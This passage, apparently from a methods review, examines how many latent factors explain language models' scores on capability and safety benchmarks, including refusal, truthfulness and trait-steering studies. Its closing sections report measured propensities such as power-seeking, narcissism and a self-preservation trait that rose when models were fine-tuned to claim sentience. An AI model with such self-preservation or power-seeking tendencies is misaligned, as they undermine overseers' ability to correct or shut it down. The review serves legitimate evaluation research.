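Some factors may reflect training or test design instead of ability. QNLI and MNLI both test the logical relation between two texts, but they load on different factors. Maimon and colleagues attribute this to the finer reasoning that QNLI requires, though familiarity with particular test formats could also separate the two. They also found that Flan-T5-XL scored highest on the factor for general language understanding and poorly on four others, which they connect to its training data. The automated judge could also add a factor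 if it consistently gives higher scores to one style of written answer.

An outside check compared the average of each model's eight skill scores with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The rank correlation was 0.73 across 13 models. The plain average of the task scores did at least as well, at about 0.86. An average of eight factors can't show whether eight was the right number, so this comparison supports the general usefulness of the scores more than the number of factors.

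### Why the counts differ

Researchers have reported one, two, four and seven dimensions in data from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Ilić and Gignac found one general factor. Sha and Zhao found a participation ratio of about two for the second version. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* selected four factors from both versions combined. Hardy and colleagues preferred a structure for the second version with a general factor and one more for each of the six benchmarks. These studies used different subsets of models, kinds of scores and definitions of a dimension.

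The range of models mainly affects how large the general factor looks. Suppose it accounts for 85% of the variance among models of all sizes, and an analyst then keeps only a group whose general ability has half the standard deviation but whose other abilities vary as much as before. The general factor's variance falls to a quarter of what it was, and its share of the total falls to 59%. The number of factors hasn't changed, but the smaller ones are easier to notice. The models that Zeng and Papailiopoulos studied range from 1 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, among those with disclosed sizes. The open models in the study by Maimon and colleagues range from 2 to 27 billion. The narrower range may be one reason Maimon and colleagues found more factors.

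The number of benchmarks in a battery limits how many factors it can identify. Ten benchmarks have only 55 variances and covariances, and a linear model with six factors has 55 free parameters, so ten benchmarks can't support a seventh factor. The practical limit is lower because a factor usually needs about three tests to be clearly distinguishable from the random error in any one of them. A study with ten benchmarks can therefore find a few broad abilities at most.

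*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports finding one factor in ten standard benchmarks. Its researchers then adapted three tests from human neuropsychology. Raven's matrices require finding abstract patterns, a box-searching task tests spatial working memory, and the Wisconsin card sorting test requires noticing when a hidden rule has changed. Scores on these tests correlated positively with scores on the benchmarks, but the researchers concluded that the tests also measure something the benchmarks miss. They ran the new tests on only ten models, which is too few to count additional factors.

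Coarse scores can also hide factors. All the studies in the table use one score per task or benchmark, which averages over many questions. A skill that affects only a few questions in each benchmark has little effect on any score.

Different rules can give different counts on the same data. Suppose a general factor accounts for 75% of the variation and ten smaller factors account for 2.5% each. A rule that requires 85% of the variation keeps five factors, however large the table is. JIC would select all 11 in a large enough table but might select only the general factor in a smaller one. A prediction test would keep the factors that improve predictions, and the number of factors kept would depend on how many scores were missing.

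### Separating size from ability

Larger models are better at everything, and the general factor could mostly reflect this, as the dominant factor in Kearns's ordinary factor model seemed to. Kearns therefore proposed the structured capabilities model, in which size helps to predict capabilities, and capabilities determine scores, apart from measurement error. Size can therefore raise many scores without being one of the capabilities. Kearns found that this model fitted leaderboard results better than an ordinary factor model, by measures that reward simplicity, and predicted unfamiliar benchmarks better than a scaling law.

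*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* has a similar structure, and its results suggest that size is not the whole explanation. It reports correlations between skills using the family strengths α_l, which are estimated after accounting for size and the amount of training data. The strengths in MATH and BBH still correlate above 0.5, so some families are better at both than their size and training data would predict. Better data or training methods could explain this, since the framework does not account for data quality or training method.

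These methods require knowing how large each model is. At least 47 of the 84 models in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table are closed, and their developers rarely disclose this. An analyst could use release date or price as a rough substitute for size, but both are also related to other things.

Whether to remove the effect of model size depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If larger models reason better, the difference in reasoning is real even though size caused it, so an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do should keep it. Removing the effect of size makes sense for finding out which developers get more ability from a given size, or whether two skills are related for reasons other than size.

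### Can a few factors describe uneven abilities?

The 2025 paper on the ADeLe evaluation method argues that evaluators should define the dimensions in advance instead of extracting them from the scores of whatever models exist. In its view, a small number of factors conflicts with how visibly uneven models' abilities are. ADeLe rates each question on fixed scales for what it demands, such as reasoning or subject knowledge, and describes a model by how high a demand it can meet on each scale.

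In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, GPT-5 performed unevenly on two versions of a box-searching task. It scored 0.63 when the boxes were shown only as an image and 0.99 when the same information also appeared as text. People did about equally well on both versions.

Factors describe only how models differ from one another, and all models share many weaknesses. If every model scores 40 points lower on the image version of a test than on the text version, the gap doesn't add a factor. A battery can therefore have one factor even if every model in it is excellent at some tasks and terrible at others.

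This answers only part of the objection, because some of the unevenness differs between models. On the image versions of the box-searching task, the ten models' scores ranged from 0 to 1, and some models gained much more than others when text was added. An analyst might well find a separate visual factor in a battery with many image tests. The ten standard benchmarks gave a simpler result partly because of what they tested.

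A low count also applies only to the models in the table. A developer could train a model that is unusually good with images and weak at everything else, and the same battery might then need another factor. So far, the structure has carried over fairly well to new releases. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores for 27 models using only data from before each model's release, plus five of the model's own scores. The median error was 4.8 points, close to the 4.6 points in their main test. But this is again a median, so it is weak evidence about the occasional model with an unusual strength.

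Scales defined in advance have the advantage that their meaning doesn't change when new models arrive. They can also measure an ability on which all current models are equal, which factor analysis can't detect. However, the scales may not be distinct in practice. If two of them rise together in every model, reporting both adds little information about how models differ.

An analyst can combine the two approaches by using the demand ratings to fix which tests load on which factors, then adding free factors to see whether they lower an information criterion. If they do, the models differ in some way that the scales miss; otherwise, the scales are enough to describe the differences this table can detect. The number of factors doesn't indicate whether a model has reached a particular level of a dangerous ability, so an evaluator who needs to know that should still measure the ability directly.

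## What propensity and safety batteries have shown

Studies of how AI models tend to behave have reported between two and five factors. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks. *BenchMIRT* (Ai2, 2026) combined safety benchmarks with reasoning benchmarks. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) gave models a questionnaire about their own behaviour. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) changed one trait at a time and measured which other traits changed with it.

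| Study | Rows | Columns | Basis for the number | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 different models | 8 benchmark scores | Fit index and parallel analysis | 3 |
| The same study | 134 different models | 5,055 items | BIC | 2 |
| Ai2 | 100 different models | Over 34,000 items from 16 benchmarks | None given | 2 |
| Contreras | 25 different models, each tested repeatedly | 240 questionnaire items | Fit, replication and interpretability | 5 |
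| Hunter and colleagues | 73 to 89 variants of one model, for each of three models | 19 traits | Parallel analysis | 3 |

The factors in the first three studies describe how models differ from one another, while those in the last study describe how one model's traits change together when someone alters it.

### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected 192 chat models' answers to 5,255 benchmark prompts. Five of the benchmarks, including HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, test whether a model refuses harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard tests whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful. TruthfulQA tests truthfulness, and Health-ORSC tests models on health requests whose harm depends on the context. Only 134 models had a valid score on every prompt, and those models' answers differed on 5,055 of the prompts.

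The researchers fitted a one-factor logistic model to each benchmark separately, which gave every AI model eight scores. They then applied factor analysis to the 134 by 8 table and kept three factors:

- Refusal strictness: HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, a third test of harmful requests, load at one end, and OR-Bench-Hard loads at the other.
- Truthfulness: TruthfulQA loads with Do-Not-Answer, another test of harmful requests. This factor is almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness.
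- Contextual harm: AdvBench, also a test of harmful requests, loads with Health-ORSC. This factor correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness.

The first factor is the best supported. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and both correlate at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, so models that refuse more harmful requests usually refuse more harmless ones too. The two kinds of benchmark still share one factor, because a factor can raise some scores and lower others. But averaging the scores partly cancels the shared factor, and a model can score higher on several benchmarks by refusing more of everything.

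The other two factors are less well supported because each depends on only two benchmarks. The pairing of Do-Not-Answer with TruthfulQA is also odd, since Do-Not-Answer was designed to test refusals. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries of the loadings, not as validated traits.

The contextual harm factor may partly reflect how the benchmarks were scored. AdvBench and Health-ORSC use string matching, which searches an answer for set phrases, while the other six benchmarks use trained models as graders. If string matching misses the way some models phrase refusals, those models could get misleading scores on both AdvBench and Health-ORSC. Regrading the same answers with a language model would show whether the factor still appears.

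Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues argue in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) that safety benchmarks target different kinds of harm and don't measure one common competence. The three factors support this, though HarmBench and SORRY-Bench overlap so much that each adds little to the other.

### One data set, several answers

The evidence for exactly three factors is mixed even in the small table. One factor explains 47% of the variation, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. The comparative fit index, which measures how much better a model fits than one with no correlations, rises from 0.88 with two factors to 0.97 with three, above the usual minimum of 0.95. Parallel analysis gave three factors in one version and two in another. A second fit index, which measures the remaining misfit, never met its usual standard.

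The researchers also fitted factor models directly to the 134 by 5,055 table of items. We calculated the deviances from their log-likelihoods.

| Factors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviance | 532,588 | 496,598 | 474,004 | 459,212 |
| Fall from previous | – | 35,990 | 22,594 | 14,792 |
| AIC | 552,807 | 526,926 | 514,439 | 509,751 |
| BIC | 582,104 | 570,869 | 573,025 | 582,976 |
| Held-out log-likelihood | −281,521 | −266,803 | −260,009 | −257,724 |

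BIC selects two factors, while AIC is still improving at four, the largest number tried. The held-out log-likelihood, which measures how well each factor model predicts the answers of AI models left out of the fit, is also still improving at four, but the gains shrink quickly. The typical probability a factor model assigns to an actual answer is 66.0% with one factor, 67.4% with two, 68.1% with three and 68.4% with four.

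Parallel analysis with shuffled answers gave 22 components. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat this only as an upper bound, because items far outnumber models. They conclude that there are at least two dimensions and that a third adds modest structure.

These answers conflict partly because BIC and the held-out test serve different purposes. The held-out test also left out models at random rather than whole families, so quirks shared within a family could have improved its predictions.

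### What JIC's penalty would select

We can use the same deviances to illustrate JIC's penalty. This is our own calculation, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not use JIC. The table is complete and has more items than models, so the penalty per factor is

5,055 · ln 134 = 24,759

The second factor lowers the deviance by 35,990, which is more than the penalty. The third lowers it by 22,594, which is 9% less than the penalty, so the penalty would select two factors.

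This doesn't independently confirm BIC's answer, because BIC's penalty is almost identical for this table. It also isn't a true JIC result, because JIC requires the joint likelihood and these likelihoods are marginal. A joint fit would add roughly 900 to the fall for each factor, by the approximation in Chen and Li that links the two likelihoods. The third factor would then miss the penalty by about 1,300 instead of 2,165.

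The fits are also regularized, meaning a prior distribution pulls the loadings towards zero. This keeps the estimates stable with only 134 models, but it probably reduces the benefit of each extra factor. An unregularized joint fit might therefore select three factors.

The third factor improves the fit by much more than independent random error would. We estimate the noise gain for a table of this shape at roughly 6,835. The third factor lowers the deviance by more than three times that amount, and the fourth by more than twice that amount. AIC's penalty of about 10,100 per factor is also above the noise gain, so its selection of four factors probably isn't due to random error alone.

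JIC could therefore be selecting too few factors, as it did in simulated tables with one long side. By our calculation, a propensity with a loading of 1 must affect at least 580 items for JIC to count it. Four of the eight benchmarks, including HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, have fewer items than that, so JIC could miss a real propensity that only one of those four measures.

The rival explanation is local dependence, such as errors that related models share. Alibaba's Qwen models make up 36 of the 192 models in the study. If the proportion is the same among the 134, about 25 of those are Qwen models. Using the earlier formula for family errors, we estimate that a correlation of only 0.14 between their errors would lower the deviance as much as the third factor does, and a correlation of 0.08 would lower it as much as the fourth. The 192 models also include both GPT-4o mini and a dated snapshot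 of it, which may be nearly the same model.

Shared graders and near-duplicate prompts could have a similar effect. The researchers could test for a quirk of Qwen models by holding out one developer's models at a time, and for a grader's preference by regrading some answers.

### When the best response is in the middle

The factor model assumes that raising a factor always moves a test's score in the same direction. This assumption is reasonable for capabilities, because better reasoning rarely lowers a reasoning score. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that the assumption often fails for propensities, because an AI model can have too much or too little of one.

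Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payoff, at $15. A very cautious model takes the first option and a reckless one takes the third, so only models with moderate risk aversion choose correctly.

They describe such items with the product of two logistic curves:

P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the model's propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the ideal band, a sets how steep the curve is at those limits, and σ is the logistic function. The factor A scales the curve so that the probability of success reaches one in the middle of the band. If u is infinite, a higher propensity never lowers the probability of success, and the formula becomes the ordinary logistic model.

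This problem arises when the same item penalises both extremes of a trait. Refusal strictness does not cause it, although the best overall level is probably somewhere in the middle. Stricter refusal always helps on a HarmBench item and always hurts on an OR-Bench-Hard item, so the factor model can represent both by giving them loadings with opposite signs.

Psychologists have long known about such items from attitude surveys. For example, a moderate statement about capital punishment appeals to moderates and puts off people with strong views on either side. Unfolding models describe these responses. *Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs* (Tay and Ng, 2018) describes a mathematical result showing that principal component analysis of such data finds two components when there is only one scale. *Why Factor-Analysis Often Is the Incorrect Model for Analyzing Bipolar Concepts* (Vanschuur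 and Kiers, 1994) reports that researchers pointed out the extra factor in the early 1960s, but analysts still often interpreted the two factors as unrelated dimensions.

An invented example shows where the extra factor comes from. Five models differ only in risk aversion, θ. Each test has an ideal level of risk aversion, b, and a model's score on that test is 100 − 10(θ − b)².

| Model's risk aversion | Test with b = −1 | Test with b = 0 | Test with b = 1 |
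|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 90 | 60 | 10 |
| −1 | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| 0 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| 1 | 60 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 60 | 90 |

Expanding the square gives

score = (100 − 10b²) + 20b · θ − 10 · θ²

The first term is the test's intercept, and the second is a factor, θ, with a loading of 20b. The third has the form of another factor, θ², with a loading of −10 on every test. One propensity therefore produces two factors. After centring, their squared singular values are 8,000 and 4,200, so the extra factor accounts for 34% of the variation.

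The two outer tests measure the same propensity with ideal levels on opposite sides, but their scores correlate at only −0.48. An analyst could easily conclude that they measure two partly separate traits. The extra factor also raises or lowers all three scores together, so it could be mistaken for general good behaviour.

A better criterion would not help, because the table needs two factors under the ordinary model. JIC would be right to select two, and a larger table would only make that answer more certain. If scores do not fall with the squared distance from the ideal level, the table can need more than two factors.

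The analyst can check for this artefact by plotting each model's value on the second factor against its value on the first. In the example, the points form a curve, with the models at both extremes of the first factor lowest on the second. Two separate propensities would normally scatter the points more widely.

An analyst can also fit an unfolding model. The model in *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* (2026) can represent both items that peak at a middle level and items that peak at an extreme, so the analyst doesn't have to sort them in advance. Polak, Heiser and de Rooij (2009), in *Two types of single-peaked data*, instead propose correspondence analysis, a relative of principal component analysis.

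Test designers can also avoid middle-level items by giving each item a limit on only one side. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, releasing 8,376 artificial items for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to need for power, each measured on a scale from −3 to +3. For each propensity, half of the items have a lower limit, so the right answer might suit all models above −2, and half have an upper limit, so it might suit all models below +2. An ordinary factor model can handle both kinds.

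Some items may not work as intended. A language model judged the suitable range for each item without seeing the intended one. Its range matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of the items and was within one level at both ends for 83.2%. The battery's scoring guides also allow for middle ranges, so researchers who use them to rate existing benchmarks may still find items that penalise both extremes.

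### Safety benchmarks that measure reasoning

A safety score can depend on capability as well as propensity. Ai2 studied this by fitting a logistic model with several dimensions to the answers of 100 open-weight language models on 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten belong to a safety suite, but the fitting method didn't use these labels. The fit produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety.

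The table shows how some benchmark scores correlate with each dimension. The sign of a factor is arbitrary, and here safer models have lower values on the safety dimension.

| Benchmark | What it tests | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| StrongReject | Refusing harmful requests | −0.16 | −0.84 |
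| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

BBQ and WMDP belong to the safety suite, but their scores mostly track reasoning. A BBQ question may require a model to work out who did what before any stereotype matters. On WMDP, lacking hazardous knowledge counts as safe, so models that reason better score lower.

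Given these results, the truthfulness factor, one of three found in the study of eight safety benchmarks, could partly be general ability, because reliably true answers require knowledge. The study included no reasoning tests. Adding a few to its table would show whether truthfulness remains a separate factor.

Ai2 reports that the same two dimensions appeared each time it repeated the analysis, but its announcement doesn't include a rule for choosing how many dimensions to keep. We therefore read the result as showing two dominant dimensions, and there could be any number of smaller ones. We estimate that a third dimension with a loading of 1 would have to affect about 4,900 of the 34,000 items to be included under JIC.

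Ai2 may not have found harmful and harmless requests at opposite ends of one dimension because it had few harmless requests. Harmless requests from OR-Bench-Hard make up about a quarter of the items in the other study. In Ai2's data, WildJailbreak has only 250 harmless requests among its 2,250 items, and those were more closely related to reasoning than to safety. Ai2 notes that other benchmarks could produce other dimensions, and that all the models it tested came out by March 2025.

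### Questionnaires and behaviour

Contreras wrote 300 items about behaviours that vary between language models, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. The factor analysis used the 240 items on which models rated how strongly they agreed with a statement about themselves. Contreras compared solutions with five to nine factors and kept five: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity.

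Parallel analysis had suggested 19 factors, most of which Contreras dismissed as minor effects of the method. The repeated runs could also have caused this high number. The analysis used 15 runs from each of 25 models, or 375 rows. In a random table of 375 unrelated rows and 240 columns, the largest eigenvalue is about 3.2. But if each model gave random answers and repeated them exactly in every run, the table would have 24 eigenvalues above 4, even though the answers reflected no common traits. A random table with only 25 rows has a largest eigenvalue of about 17, which would be a fairer threshold.

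The five factors were almost identical in the first 15 runs and the last 15. The similarity between their loadings was at least 0.957 for every factor, where 1 is a perfect match. Both halves contain the same 25 models, so the match shows that these models answer consistently. It doesn't show that another 25 models would have the same five factors.

Removing one developer's models at a time is a better test, and it left most of the structure intact. The exception was verbosity, whose similarity fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models.

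Contreras then checked whether the questionnaire scores matched behaviour. The 25 models wrote 2,500 answers to ordinary user prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the answers on the same five traits. Questionnaire scores and human ratings correlated at only 0.09 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Three language models also rated the answers, and their ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.51. The raters therefore saw differences between the models that the questionnaire scores did not reflect.

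Guardedness is the clearest failure, because its human ratings were the most reliable but correlated at −0.14 with the questionnaire scores. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, although its confidence interval also included zero. When Contreras tested the same topics with short scenarios instead of statements, the scores from the two formats were unrelated.

The five factors therefore describe how models answer questions about themselves, so an evaluator can't use them to count behavioural propensities. Some of the five could also be artefacts of statements that describe a middle level of a trait. A model could disagree with a statement about moderate caution because it is more cautious than that or because it is less cautious. Tay and Ng expect this kind of response mainly when people describe their own typical behaviour, and the models were also describing themselves.

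### Many variants of one model

Hunter and colleagues measured behaviour directly, using a language model to rate answers from 0 to 100 on 24 traits, including power-seeking, honesty and care for the user. They raised each trait in turn in Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, using up to four methods on each model: instructions, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on examples, and reinforcement learning. They also lowered seven of the traits by fine-tuning.

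The factor analysis covered the 19 traits closest to those in human psychology. Each model had its own table, with one row per run that successfully changed the intended trait. Parallel analysis supported three factors for both Qwen models and four for Nemotron, but the researchers kept three for all three models.

Narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking and power-seeking load on the first factor. Agreeableness and care for the user load on the second, and punitiveness loads on it in the opposite direction. Honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics load on the third. Each model's factors had a similarity of at least 0.92 to those of the other two models, compared with 0.58 for the top 5% of shuffled tables.

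This replication is stronger than repeating a questionnaire with the same models. But the researchers used the same examples and automated judge for all three models. If the examples of narcissistic answers also sound power-seeking, training on them will raise both traits in any model. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that their data never cleanly elicited a single trait, so the factors may partly describe the examples.

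The number of factors also depends on which runs the table includes. When the researchers kept only the fine-tuning runs that raised a trait, each table had 14 to 18 rows, and parallel analysis supported just one or two factors, possibly because there were so few rows. The researchers chose which traits to raise, so the runs aren't a random sample of the ways a model could change. Adding more runs aimed at power-seeking and narcissism, for example, would make the first factor larger.

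A three-factor summary would miss at least one trait that matters for safety. Self-preservation is almost unrelated to the three factors, and its largest average loading is −0.07. But benign changes raised it more often than any other concerning trait. For example, fine-tuning models to claim that they are sentient increased it by 1.10 on the study's standardised scale.
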